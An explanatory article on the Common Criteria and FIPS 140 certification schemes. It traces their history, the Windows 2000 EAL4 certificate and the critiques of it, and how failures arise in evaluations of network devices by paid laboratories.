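# Common Criteria and FIPS 140: security certification by laboratories that vendors pay

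## How vendors, laboratories and governments share the work

Common Criteria and FIPS 140 are the two main government-backed schemes for certifying the security of IT products. Common Criteria is an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards against written security claims. FIPS 140 is a narrower US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the components that hold keys and carry out encryption. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) explains that in both schemes the vendor chooses a commercial laboratory and pays it to test the product. A government body then uses the laboratory's report to decide whether to issue a certificate.

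A Common Criteria evaluation usually costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes months to years, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's survey of how these evaluations go wrong. Vendors accept this mainly because some customers are not allowed to buy products without a certificate. Since July 2002, US policy has required an evaluation for commercial security products that agencies buy for national security systems, which are government systems that hold classified information or serve intelligence work. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, lists three ways to satisfy the rule: a certificate from the US Common Criteria scheme, one from a foreign scheme that the United States recognises, or a FIPS 140 validation. The policy allowed some exceptions, for instance where no evaluated product used the latest technology. The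 rule did not cover other federal systems, but ten of the agencies that GAO surveyed had bought evaluated products for them.

### From government testers to paid laboratories

At first, the US government did the testing itself. In 1970 a Defense Department task force under Willis Ware recommended that experts acting for the agency responsible for a computer system inspect and test it before it handled classified data. The National Security Agency (NSA) put a version of this into practice in 1983 with the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. It sorted operating systems into classes from C1 up to A1, and NSA engineers decided which class a product had reached.

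These engineers did not depend on the vendor for their fees, and they could be strict. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recalls that an early draft of the criteria named IBM's access control product RACF as a candidate for class C2. In 1984 the evaluators gave it the lower class C1. People at the time thought this was because RACF did not ensure that a new file was free of data from deleted ones. Lipner, who reviewed drafts of the Orange Book and later ran secure development at Microsoft, also recalls that evaluators demanded design documents even for the lower classes, where the Orange Book required little. He says vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but were of no use to the programmers.

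The process was also slow. According to Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, a vendor needed a government sponsor to enter it, and a product often then waited two to three years. By then the certified version was well behind what was on the market. Lipner's yearly counts show no more than six completed evaluations in any year before 1994, when they peaked at 17. The total for 1984 to 1998 was 76, including some repeat evaluations of the same product.

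European governments had meanwhile built a different system around their own criteria, known as ITSEC. Government laboratories evaluated products only at the highest levels. At the other levels, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory that the government regulated. NSA evaluated only American vendors' products, and European countries ran their own schemes, so a company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to have its products evaluated twice. Talks on a single set of criteria began in the early 1990s, and by the end of the decade Common Criteria had replaced both the Orange Book and ITSEC, keeping the European division of labour.

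Governments had practical reasons to agree. Anderson and Fuloria, who criticise the result, write that the authorities hoped to get more evaluated products at lower cost by extending evaluation from defence to a much wider range of products. The American scheme, which grew out of NSA's own evaluation programme, had similar stated aims. *Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)* (Larsen, Burton and colleagues, 2006), a study for the Defense Department, lists cost-effective evaluation and the growth of a private testing industry among the scheme's objectives.

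The change increased the number of evaluated products. The US list grew from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with another 142 products in evaluation. Some of that growth must be due to the 2002 purchasing rule, which created demand for evaluations just as the laboratories added capacity. It is harder to establish whether the products became more secure, because the scheme did not measure this. GAO found that officials had never collected data on the flaws that evaluations uncovered. The officials blamed the confidentiality agreements between laboratories and vendors.

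Doubts about quality later led several national schemes to change their method. In the late 1990s, outside researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products, and by Lipner's account, evaluated products withstood this scrutiny no better than others. The schemes concluded that long examinations of design documents had brought little benefit, and they moved to narrow lists of required features, each with a prescribed test. The United States has gone furthest in this direction, so the documents below exist in an older and a newer style.

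### The documents and the grades

A vendor that wants a Common Criteria certificate for its firewall first decides which part of the product the laboratory will examine. This part is called the **target of evaluation**. Everything else belongs to the "operational environment", about which the vendor may make assumptions. For example, if the firewall relies on a company directory to check administrators' passwords, the vendor can declare that the directory does this properly, and the laboratory will not test it.

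The vendor writes a document called the Security Target, which states which parts of the product will be evaluated, the assumptions and the security claims. The laboratory evaluates the product only against this document, so two firewalls can both be certified after quite different checks.

A **Protection Profile**, a standard set of requirements for one category of product, such as firewalls or smart cards, limits this freedom. Government agencies or groups of specialists usually write these profiles. Under the older approach, a vendor could claim conformance to a profile, add requirements to it, or use none. The US scheme now requires exact conformance, which means the Security Target must match the profile, with no requirements added or dropped. The 2022 edition of the standard made this an official option.

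The older style also includes an **Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL)**, a grade for how thoroughly the laboratory evaluated the product. A higher EAL does not mean that the product has more or better security features. Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) defines seven levels, each of which adds to the evidence that the vendor must supply or the work that the laboratory must do. From EAL2 upwards, each level also sets how strong an attacker the product must withstand in the laboratory's **vulnerability analysis**, the search for exploitable flaws.

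| Level | Official name | Attacker strength | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | None stated | Independent tests, a check of the manuals and a search for publicly known flaws |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic | The vendor's basic design and its own test results |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Basic | Wider test coverage and controls on the development site |
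| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Enhanced-basic | More design detail and the implementation, such as source code |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Moderate | Design descriptions in a semi-formal notation |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | High | A mathematical model of selected security policies |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | High | Formal specifications and independent confirmation of all the vendor's tests |

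The standard describes EAL4 as the highest level that a vendor is likely to find economical for an existing product line. For EAL5 and above, the vendor would normally design the product for that level from the start. A plus sign, as in "EAL4+", means that the vendor has added individual requirements from higher levels. The United States has retired EALs for its own evaluations, but other countries still use them, and many of the certificates in the cases that follow include one.

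### One certificate, step by step

In the United States the certification body is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) founded it in 1997, and NSA manages its validation work. Larsen and colleagues charted the certification process in 2006, and its outline has not changed since. The firewall would go through roughly the following steps.

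The vendor first picks a Protection Profile and writes the Security Target, as well as the design descriptions, manuals and test records that the laboratory will need. Laboratory officials told GAO that preparing these documents took about six months on average before testing could begin. The vendor may hire a consultant to write them, or even the evaluation laboratory, so long as a separate group there does the writing and the laboratory can show that it keeps this work separate from the evaluation.

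Next the vendor chooses a laboratory, of which there were ten in 2006, and negotiates a price. The laboratory sends the Security Target to NIAP with a work plan and a schedule. If NIAP accepts the package, it assigns a validator, a reviewer who follows the evaluation to its end, and the firewall appears on a public list of products in evaluation.

The laboratory's evaluators then follow the vendor's manuals to put the firewall in its **evaluated configuration**, the exact version and settings that the certificate will cover. They run the required tests and usually do the vulnerability analysis last. The validator approves the test plan, may watch some of the tests, and reads sections of the report as they arrive. Under the older US rules, NSA also ran its own tests and vulnerability analysis for evaluations above EAL4, after the laboratory had finished.

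NIAP officials told GAO that nearly every product had software flaws and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average, though given the missing data this can only have been an estimate. A vendor whose product fails a test can repair it, or withdraw the claim and take the feature out of the evaluation. Withdrawal is harder under exact conformance, where a firewall that lacks one mandatory feature cannot claim the profile. It was much easier under the older style, and a buyer who saw only the certificate would not have known that a feature had been taken out.

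At the end of the evaluation, the laboratory sends NIAP a confidential **evaluation technical report**, which records what the laboratory examined and justifies each verdict. Once the validator accepts it, NIAP issues the certificate and publishes the Security Target and a shorter **certification report** (called a validation report in the US) that summarises the work. Outsiders can read what the vendor claimed and what the government concluded, but the vendor, the laboratory and the government keep the detailed evidence linking the two.

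The vendor pays for nearly all of this. In 2006 the government still paid for the review, and NIAP was planning to seek a law that would let it charge for reviews. NIAP was also short of validators, who do the reviews. It had lost about ten in fiscal year 2005, and a new one needed 12 to 24 months to become proficient. A similar shortage has since caused long queues for FIPS 140 validation. Any protection that government review offers against lenient laboratories depends on a small number of trained reviewers having time to read the laboratories' work.

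Once certified, the firewall goes on NIAP's list. The scheme's director said in a presentation that the list held more than 250 products in March 2025 (Rolf, 2025, *US NIAP Overview*). Certificates stay on the international Common Criteria list for five years and then move to an archive. If the vendor releases a new version in the meantime, it can pay for a new evaluation or ask the certification body to review only the changes.

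### Who may run a laboratory

In the United States, a Common Criteria laboratory needs NIAP's approval and accreditation from a NIST programme, which checks it against the general international standard for testing laboratories (ISO/IEC 17025) and specific rules for security evaluation. Accreditation involves a fee, an on-site assessment and proficiency tests. To keep it, a laboratory must complete at least one commercial evaluation a year under NIAP's oversight. Reviewers assign penalty points for problems in its results, and NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP* (2013), which sets out these requirements, tells laboratories to stay below 12 points over two years. GAO noted that accreditation recognises a laboratory's competence but does not guarantee any particular test. Laboratories that test cryptographic modules need a separate accreditation. NIST stopped taking new applications for it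 in January 2025 because the programme that issues FIPS 140 certificates lacked the staff to assess new laboratories in reasonable time.

### FIPS 140: the module and its four levels

The US and Canadian governments jointly run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which certifies **cryptographic modules** against FIPS 140. The roles are the same as in Common Criteria. The vendor pays an accredited laboratory, and the CMVP reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. A Common Criteria vendor writes its own security claims or adopts a profile for its type of product, while FIPS 140 sets one list of requirements for every module and the vendor chooses only the security level.

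A module may be a chip, a plug-in card, a software library or a combination of these. The vendor defines a boundary around it, and the laboratory tests what is inside. An application that calls a validated library is normally outside the boundary, so it does not affect the certificate, even though it can use the library incorrectly or leak the data before encrypting it.

The four levels differ most visibly in physical protection:

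- Level 1 asks for approved algorithms, correctly implemented, and no physical protection beyond ordinary production-quality parts. Most software modules sit here.
- Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering, and requires the module to check that an operator holds an authorised role.
- Level 3 requires the module to resist intrusion, for example by erasing its keys when someone opens the case, and to identify each operator individually.
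- Level 4 requires protection on every side, so that the module detects an attempt to get in from any direction and erases its keys. It must also cope with abnormal voltage and temperature, which attackers use to provoke errors.

FIPS 140-3 has replaced FIPS 140-2 and keeps the four levels. Larsen and colleagues note that Federal Information Processing Standards, the series that gives FIPS 140 its name, bind the federal government in general but exempt national security systems. The 2002 purchasing policy then extended FIPS 140 to those systems as one of three accepted routes.

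### Recognition between countries

Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates so that vendors like the firewall maker can sell abroad without paying for certification again. Cyprus became the 36th participant in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. About half of the participants issue certificates (18 schemes did so in March 2023), and the rest only accept them.

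In 2006 members of the arrangement recognised each other's evaluations up to EAL4. A new version in 2014 limited recognition to evaluations up to EAL2, which can also cover how the vendor handles flaws found later, and evaluations against a collaborative Protection Profile, which an international group of specialists writes for a whole product category. The arrangement doesn't oblige any government to rely on another's evaluations beyond these limits. A group of European countries has long had a separate agreement that covers higher levels and is mainly useful to makers of smart cards and similar devices.

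The United Kingdom, a founding member of Common Criteria, closed its certification scheme in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre argued that evaluating individual products was becoming less important to overall security, that British developers and buyers showed little demand, and that the scheme was no longer a good use of its resources. The UK no longer issues certificates but still recognises those from other members.

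### What a certificate means

Patel explains most exactly what a Common Criteria certificate means: an accredited laboratory examined a specific version of a product, in a specific configuration, against the requirements in its Security Target and by the standard's published methodology, and a national scheme reviewed that work. The certificate therefore does not cover the next software version, and it effectively lapses when the customer turns on a setting that was off in the evaluated configuration. Features outside the target of evaluation may never have been tested, even those that customers use most.

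Certification also does not mean that the product has no vulnerabilities. The US committee that sets security policy for national security systems has said that a place on the list shows that a product met its claims, but does not by itself make the product secure. Canada's certification body, the Cyber Centre, says on its *Common Criteria* page that a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty. It still advises organisations to buy certified products, in part because an independent laboratory has verified the vendor's claims. The two positions are consistent, but they leave buyers with a good deal of work, because they have to read the Security Target to learn what the laboratory verified.

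Ware's task force recognized part of this problem in 1970 and proposed separate certifications for a system's design and for each installation, with periodic recertification. Murdoch and colleagues observe that Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certify only the design. The customer's own security staff have to check whether the firewall is installed as the manual prescribes, with a directory that actually checks passwords, because no laboratory has done so.

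## Windows 2000 and the meaning of its EAL4 certificate

In October 2002 NIAP certified Windows 2000 at EAL4, the highest level at which countries then recognised one another's certificates. Microsoft (2002) said it had sought the certificate to give customers an independent validation of the system's security features. In an interview that Microsoft published, Mike Nash, who ran the company's security business, said that no other operating system had been evaluated at so high a level with so broad a set of real-world scenarios. The documents behind the certificate support a much narrower claim than resistance to hackers, though customers could easily have taken Nash's statement to mean that Windows 2000 would resist them.

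The certificate covered three editions of Windows 2000, each with Service Pack 3 and one further patch, on eight Compaq and Dell models. The full grade was EAL4+ because Microsoft also had to show it had procedures for tracking and fixing reported flaws. According to the National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), a laboratory of the contractor SAIC evaluated the product, and validators from the Aerospace Corporation reviewed the work for the government. The cover of Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) lists SAIC as the company that prepared it, so the same firm wrote the security claims and tested the product against them. The scheme's rules allow this if separate groups do the two jobs.

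A customer who installed a later service pack was no longer running the evaluated configuration. The certificate stayed valid for almost ten years, until September 2012, according to *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server*, an entry in sec-certs' public database of certificates.

### A profile for a friendly network

Microsoft claimed that Windows 2000 conformed to the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP), which NSA had issued in 1999. Under the profile, an operating system must identify its users, let them control who can open their files, and keep a log of security events. The profile requires only EAL3, but Microsoft chose EAL4, one level higher.

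The Security Target takes several assumptions about users and networks from the profile:

- Every other system that Windows 2000 communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security policy.
- All connections to peripheral devices are inside controlled premises, and the communication lines have adequate protection.
- Authorised users cooperate, in a benign environment.
- Administrators are competent, follow the manuals, and are neither careless nor hostile.

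The first assumption excludes the Internet, since no organisation manages every machine on it. NIAP's validators described the intended setting as "a relatively benign environment", in which all users may see information of the same sensitivity. They added that users might try to get around the controls, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that users cooperate. The expected attacker was probably an employee who tries to open a colleague's files, not a skilled intruder.

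Microsoft also left e-mail, web-based applications, the certificate authority and firewall functions out of the target of evaluation. Many customers would have bought a Windows server to run one of these. But Microsoft added about 25 functional requirements that were not in the profile, covering features such as file encryption, encrypted network connections and limits on each user's disk space. SAIC therefore had to check more features, but the assumptions about the network still applied to all of them.

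Two of the profile's requirements are missing from the Security Target. The first was to let administrators choose in advance which events to log. Windows 2000 met a related requirement, to let them search the log afterwards, and NIAP decided that the two were meant as alternatives, although the profile made both mandatory. The second called for tests of the underlying hardware. Microsoft and SAIC argued that it did not apply, because the hardware was part of the target of evaluation, and NIAP agreed "after considerable discussion". Both rulings look reasonable, and NIAP published them. In the hardware dispute, though, SAIC, the laboratory that was supposed to judge the product, argued its client's case to NIAP.

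### Shapiro's two objections

Jonathan Shapiro, who worked on operating system security at Johns Hopkins University, wrote the best-known criticism of the certificate. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that someone linked to Shapiro's essay whenever Common Criteria came up on the technology site Slashdot.

In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro argued that an EAL is useless to a buyer who does not know which requirements it refers to. A program that reliably paints the screen red could earn EAL4, but it would not help a customer who needs a black screen. The requirements for Windows 2000 came from CAPP. Shapiro quoted the profile's statement that it is meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against inadvertent or casual attempts to break in. The profile does not cover determined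 attacks by hostile and well-funded attackers. Shapiro therefore advised users to keep the system off the Internet, not to run e-mail, and to install only software whose developer they trusted completely.

This objection is sound, and the Security Target supports it. The objection is mainly to the profile, CAPP, which Shapiro admitted was the most complete one then available for operating systems. He also admitted that commercial Unix systems met no better standard. Shapiro had a stake in the argument because he was a developer of EROS, a research operating system that he expected to reach EAL7.

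In a mailing-list debate that November, a participant pointed out that CAPP also refers to a "moderate" level of risk. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, called such wording grade inflation. He attributed it to a fear in the Common Criteria community that people would think assurance impossibly difficult. Another participant objected that businesses considered EAL4 products good enough for serious use. Shapiro replied that the businesses were wrong, because attackers routinely broke into these systems. The certificate did not cover hostile networks, so the break-ins do not prove it false, but they do suggest that customers relied on it where it did not apply.

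Shapiro's second objection concerned EAL4 itself. He compared it to a financial audit in which the auditor checks that all the paperwork is there but never checks the numbers, and wrote that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. The Security Target contradicts this. It sets out what Microsoft had to supply and what the laboratory had to do:

| Evidence | Kind | The laboratory's task |
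|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the interfaces, components and modules | Documents | Check that they are complete and match the security claims |
| Source code | A subset of the code | Examine that subset |
| Records of change control, site security and flaw handling | Documents | Check them and confirm that Microsoft follows the site security measures |
| Manuals | Documents, with some use of the product | Install and configure the product from the manuals alone |
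| Microsoft's test plans and results | Documents about tests | Check their coverage and rerun a sample |
| The laboratory's own tests | Testing | Confirm that security functions work as described |
| Vulnerability analysis | Documents and testing | Review Microsoft's analysis, do an independent one and attempt to break in |

The evaluation still relied mostly on documents, and SAIC had to run the product for only a few of the 24 assurance requirements. In those cases it did more than the minimum. The evaluators ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations, from a stand-alone workstation to a domain controller (the server that manages a network's accounts). They also ran the manual tests and wrote new ones for areas they thought Microsoft had missed.

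Tests of this kind show whether a function works but seldom reveal a programming error that lets an attacker bypass it. To find such errors, SAIC could examine the subset of source code and try to break in, but the break-in attempts only had to show that Windows 2000 could resist an attacker with "low attack potential". Outsiders cannot judge how hard SAIC tried, because the public validation report gives no results from these attempts and lists the laboratory's test plan as proprietary.

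### Complaints about time, money and paper

By 2006 both vendors and their customers were complaining about the scheme. Of the 18 agencies in GAO's survey that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported some benefit, most often help in choosing what to buy. But ten said the products on the list were not the current versions, and seven could not find the products they needed.

GAO gathered prices and durations for EAL2 to EAL4 evaluations from the laboratories. Prices varied with the laboratory and the level, and durations with the level and the type of product. The University of Texas at Austin lecture slides *Common Criteria Evaluations* give $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months for EAL2, and $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years for EAL4. Both levels were common in 2007, when 90 of the 186 products counted on the US list were at EAL2 and 53 were at EAL4.

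People in the industry disagreed widely about how long an evaluation took. In Nextgov's *GAO* (2006), Daniel Kent of the network equipment maker Cisco said that 10 to 18 months was common and that six months should be the limit. Helmut Kurth, who directed a laboratory at the consulting firm atsec, said that testing could take as little as two to four weeks. GAO attributed the difference to vendors counting from the day they decide to seek a certificate until they receive it, and laboratories counting from the signing of the contract to the end of testing. The six months that vendors typically spent preparing documents therefore added much more to their figure than to the laboratories'.

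The emphasis on documents drew the harshest criticism. "You are testing the paperwork," Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* in 2007. Evaluators did test Windows 2000, and they test products at EAL4 in general, so Paller was wrong to claim that they did not test the product at all. But they did emphasise documents, and one laboratory told GAO that it had found flaws in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated.

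Wesley Higaki, who managed product certification at the security company Symantec, said that vendors were "just going through the motions". He thought a profile gave customers no assurance that the vendor had avoided vulnerabilities. John Pescatore, an analyst at Gartner, told Nextgov that the criteria required security features but did not require a search for exploitable weaknesses in a product's other features, so agencies were using certification as a "procurement checklist".

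### Replies from the scheme and its moderate critics

Audrey Dale, NIAP's director, acknowledged the vendors' frustration. She told Route Fifty that the government needed security, the vendors needed money, and NIAP was trying to find a compromise. She called the length of evaluations "a huge problem" but said NIAP had made some progress, for example by letting vendors have only the changes in a new release evaluated. Dale rejected Higaki's proposal for a more abstract Security Target that vendors could write earlier in development, because NIAP wanted to evaluate finished products. This left vendors little opportunity to save time, since Kurth and GAO had both suggested starting evaluations before release.

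The Defense Department also responded to GAO's finding that nobody had measured whether evaluations worked. It said that NIAP had been gathering general statistics from the laboratories through informal queries since 2004, and was preparing a form to record every change made to a product during its evaluation. The stated goal was to demonstrate that evaluations provided value, which is weaker than finding out whether they did. But officials at six of the seven vendors GAO visited said that evaluation had improved how they developed products.

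Some critics thought the scheme worth keeping in principle, including Shapiro, who by 2007 was calling it sound but not cost-effective. His main complaint had moved from the profile to secrecy. He said that customers could not confirm a laboratory's findings and that their experience with a product did not feed back into the criteria. He wanted the evidence, including source code, open to inspection, which would have suited open-source software much better than Windows.

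Richard Smith, a computer scientist who had earlier worked on evaluations for a vendor, looked at 860 evaluations from 1984 to 2005. Jackson's *The Common Criteria* reports that Smith believed evaluation made products more secure, and that he cited studies in which a typical evaluation cost $250,000 and took two years. But only 30 percent of the vendors had ever had more than one product evaluated, and about half of those taking part since 2002 appeared to have dropped out, even after allowing for mergers and business failures. Smith thought the system was not good but "better than nothing", and doubted that an ideal one existed. The dropout rate is probably the best evidence for the charge of poor value, because it reflects what vendors did with their own money. It is weaker evidence about security, since vendors could also have left because agencies, according to Smith, found the purchasing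 rule easy to evade.

### From EALs to exact conformance

NIAP later dropped EALs for its own evaluations and required exact conformance to a Protection Profile. The schemes' doubts about design documents, as Lipner describes them, were close to what Paller and Shapiro had argued.

Under this rule, Microsoft could not have dropped the two CAPP requirements from the Windows 2000 Security Target. If one of them had really been meant as an alternative, NIAP would have had to correct the profile for every vendor. A buyer could also have compared Windows 2000 with Solaris, which Sun had certified against the same profile, without working out what each company had added. With fewer design documents to write, Microsoft could have expected a shorter and cheaper evaluation.

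The drawback is that the laboratory examines less. Microsoft could not have added file encryption or its other extra features to the claims, so no evaluator would have tested them. SAIC would have received the module designs and source code only if the profile called for them, and Microsoft could not have paid for a deeper examination to set its product apart. A vendor with a new kind of product cannot get a US certificate at all until someone has written a profile for it.

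Exact conformance also makes the certificate depend more on whoever writes the profile. NSA itself issued CAPP, which assumes cooperative users and a single, well-managed network. If Microsoft had matched that profile exactly, Shapiro's first objection would have applied just as strongly.

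## A network device in a United States laboratory

Network devices are the largest part of the US scheme's work. According to Rolf, they made up 48 percent of its 81 evaluations in fiscal year 2024, compared with 26 percent for application software. Routers, switches, firewalls and VPN gateways all use the same base Protection Profile, and NIAP requires exact conformance to it.

Patel, who evaluated network and server products at a NIAP-accredited laboratory, sorts the failures in these evaluations into nine classes. The study is good evidence of how evaluations can fail, but it rests partly on one person's work at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and Patel makes no claim about how often each failure happens. Patel generalises the details from the test bench to protect client confidentiality, and takes every example tied to a named product from public documents. The profile has changed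 since 2021, and the current rules address a few of the problems Patel describes.

### A baseline without the firewall

The current requirements are in the *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2025) by the Network Device international Technical Community (ND iTC), a group of vendors, government agencies, laboratories and academics. The profile sets a minimal baseline for any device with an infrastructure role in a network. The device must protect remote management, authenticate its administrators, log security events, verify the source of software updates cryptographically, and offer some protection against common network attacks. The profile does not cover intrusion detection or virus scanning.

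Filtering traffic, the main purpose of a firewall, is not in the baseline either. A separate add-on module covers it, which ND iTC last updated in March 2026. Of the 36 network device evaluations from 2024 that Rolf breaks down by module, 16 used the base profile alone and only three included the firewall module. The buyer of a certified firewall therefore needs to check that the vendor claimed the module, because otherwise the evaluation did not cover the filtering.

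The vendor has less freedom to define the target of evaluation than Microsoft had with Windows 2000. For a physical device, the target is the entire box. For a virtual device, which is software running in a virtual machine, the vendor can choose whether to include the virtualisation software that runs it.

Patel's first class of failure is a boundary in the wrong place. If it is too broad, the vendor has to produce design evidence for parts it does not control, such as another company's library, and the evaluation stalls. If it is too narrow, the certificate leaves out features that customers rely on. Patel blames sales teams, who push to certify as much as possible, and consultants, who look for the smallest claim a laboratory can evaluate. One published Security Target from the Canadian scheme records that the vendor had to expand the boundary to satisfy the certifier. The network device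 profile removes much of this choice, though its requirements could still miss what customers care about.

In the second class, the vendor claims a profile that the product cannot meet. For example, the profile might require local log storage that the device doesn't have. The vendor then has to write new firmware, renegotiate its claims or give up. The scheme may also help. Patel cites a 2021 case in which NIAP settled a problem with local log storage by issuing a ruling on the requirement. Version 4.0 of the profile still lets vendors keep local logs in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. When Canada's Cyber Centre endorsed this version in January 2026, it strongly recommended that vendors not rely on such memory alone.

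### Setting up from the vendor's guide

The evaluators unbox the device and follow the vendor's manuals to put it in the evaluated configuration. Patel calls the evaluator the manual's first field tester. Steps may be missing or out of order, or the manual may use a menu name that changed two firmware versions ago. Sometimes only a factory reset can undo a mistake. Evaluators at least have the Security Target and the test plan to work from, which a customer's administrator usually does not.

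Even when the manual's instructions work, some devices lose their settings after a restart, so in the tests the evaluator changes a setting, restarts the device and checks that the setting is still in force. The companion document of mandatory tests (ND iTC, 2025) also requires the manual to identify any default passwords and tell administrators to change them.

Patel thinks the larger problem is that few customers read these instructions. Vendors usually put them in a Common Criteria supplement, separate from the ordinary manual, and an administrator can run a certified device for years without knowing the supplement exists. Patel blames bad guidance on writers who work from specifications and never try the procedure on a new unit.

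### Twelve cipher suites and a broken chain

The ND iTC prescribes tests for each claim in the Security Target. If the laboratory cannot complete a test successfully, the whole evaluation fails unless the certification body agrees that the test does not apply or may be changed.

Many of the tests concern TLS, the protocol that protects web connections and often the device's administration page. The Security Target lists the cipher suites that the device supports, each a combination of algorithms for setting up and encrypting a connection. The evaluator offers the device one suite at a time and records which ones it accepts. In one example from Patel, the vendor claims twelve suites and the evaluator finds nine. In another, the device silently accepts an old version of the protocol that the vendor says it rejects.

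The second error is more dangerous, since three missing suites do not by themselves help an attacker. Either error halts testing of the affected requirements while the vendor amends the Security Target, and the amendment reopens the review. Patel says such false claims are rarely deliberate. Vendors copy them from the Security Target of an earlier product, or take them from a specification sheet instead of the software they ship. In some cases the feature exists, but following the vendor's own instructions for the evaluated configuration turns it off.

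Other tests check whether the device refuses what it should. When it connects to a log server, for instance, it has to verify the server's certificate. Typically an intermediate authority has signed that certificate, and a root authority that the device trusts has signed the intermediate's. The evaluator invalidates the intermediate certificate and checks whether the device still connects. In Patel's example it does. To pass, the device must refuse the connection because the certificate is invalid, not because of some unrelated error.

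The reason for a refusal can be hard to document. If an evaluator enters a wrong password over SSH, an encrypted remote login, a recording of the network traffic shows only an encrypted exchange and then a closed connection, so the evidence for why the device closed it depends partly on the evaluator's notes. The current rules help with certificates by requiring the device to log the specific reason for the administrator, such as an expired certificate or an invalid signature, rather than a general error message.

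Patel treats poor evidence as a separate category, and both laboratories and vendors cause it. An evaluation can involve hundreds of tests, and the laboratory must tie the traffic recordings and screenshots from each one to an exact software build. If the vendor changes the build halfway through, weeks of recordings may become useless. Vendors often assemble the description of a device's interfaces from datasheets, which explain the product's purpose but not how each interface behaves.

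### Behaviour that is hard to test

The laboratory can run every prescribed test and still examine some functions much less closely than others. Patel gives three reasons.

A network device often acts as both server and client. To test it as a server, evaluators start the connection from their computer and can vary every detail. Testing it as a client requires the device to start the connection with settings that the evaluators control, and some products offer no good way to do this. Evaluators sometimes had to copy their test tools onto the device and run them there. The certificate does not show that the client side was harder to test and so probably got less attention.

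Some requirements cover what the device does when part of it fails. For example, it may have to refuse to start if a self-test fails. An evaluator often cannot cause that failure from outside, so the vendor supplies a special test build or a debugging feature that triggers it. The laboratory then tests software that differs from what customers receive.

The tests also check each requirement separately. TLS lets a client resume an earlier session without repeating the full set-up, and a separate rule requires checks for revoked certificates. No prescribed test covers what happens when a client resumes a session after its certificate has been revoked.

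Vendors also certify whole families of devices together. The 81 evaluations in 2024 covered more than 250 product configurations. Under ND iTC's rules, the laboratory may test one model in place of several if the differences between them do not affect the required security functions. The public report must list the models the laboratory tested, but the vendor can keep the argument for skipping the others confidential.

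### Cryptography that the vendor did not build

The profile's most exact requirements are for cryptography, usually the part of the product that the vendor did the least to build. The algorithms come from a software library and the randomness from a chip. NIAP requires a NIST certificate for each algorithm that NIST tests. Patel's examples of failure are all mismatches, in which the certificate covers the library but not the key size that the vendor claims, or the vendor earned it on a different processor. The laboratory cannot substitute its own tests for a missing certificate, so the evaluation stops until the vendor gets one.

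The device also needs unpredictable numbers to make keys. The vendor has to explain the physical source of the randomness, and someone has to estimate its quality from raw output. The usual measure is min-entropy, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of the most likely value. If the most likely value of an 8-bit sample has a probability of 1/16, the sample has only 4 bits of min-entropy. The measure is cautious because it assumes an attacker will guess the most likely value first.

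Patel found this assessment awkward on real hardware. The noise source is often in a chip made by another company, which will not document it. The firmware may have no supported way to read the raw noise. The analysis also needs more consecutive output than a small device can store, so evaluators wrote scripts that compressed the data and moved it off the device in pieces.

By March 2025, NIAP required a separate NIST certificate for the entropy source. Rolf describes the process as rigorous but says that vendors can reuse the certificate in later NIAP evaluations and for FIPS 140. NIST charges a fee for the review. Reuse spreads the cost over several products, but someone still has to extract the raw data from the entropy source the first time. The vendor of a virtual device may not be able to identify where the randomness comes from, because it passes through hardware and software that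 the vendor does not control.

Destroying keys raises a similar difficulty. Flash memory spreads writes across the chip to reduce wear, so an old copy of a key can survive after the software has overwritten it. The vendor has to show that no copy remains, even though the hardware wasn't designed to reveal leftover copies.

### What the vulnerability analysis requires

A buyer who learns that certified products undergo penetration testing might picture skilled attackers spending weeks on the device. The required work is much narrower. ND iTC sets out roughly these steps:

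1. The vendor lists the device's hardware and software components with their versions, and the evaluator checks the list against the security functions in the Security Target.
2. The evaluator searches eight public sources for known flaws in the product and its components, including the US National Vulnerability Database, and checks the component makers' websites for patches.
3. The evaluator adds any suspicions from reading the manuals and running the functional tests, and scans the device for open network ports.
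4. The evaluator tries to disprove each suspected flaw, from the vendor's information or with a penetration test.

Fuzzing, which feeds software random inputs to make it fail, is recommended but optional. Security researchers find many unknown flaws this way, so a laboratory that skips fuzzing is less likely to find new ones.

The device only has to withstand an attacker of "basic" strength. Patel describes this as someone with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge, and points out that certified products tend to attract stronger attackers. If the evaluator confirms a flaw that a basic attacker could exploit, the vendor must fix it. If the vendor, the laboratory and the certification body agree that only a stronger attacker could exploit the flaw, the vendor can usually leave it unfixed. The laboratory then records the flaw in the confidential evaluation technical report.

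The public report lists the known flaws that the search returned and states that no flaws remain that a basic attacker could exploit. It gives no details of flaws that the evaluators found themselves. Publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, but withholding these details means that the government and the vendor may know of a weakness in a certified firewall that its buyers cannot learn about.

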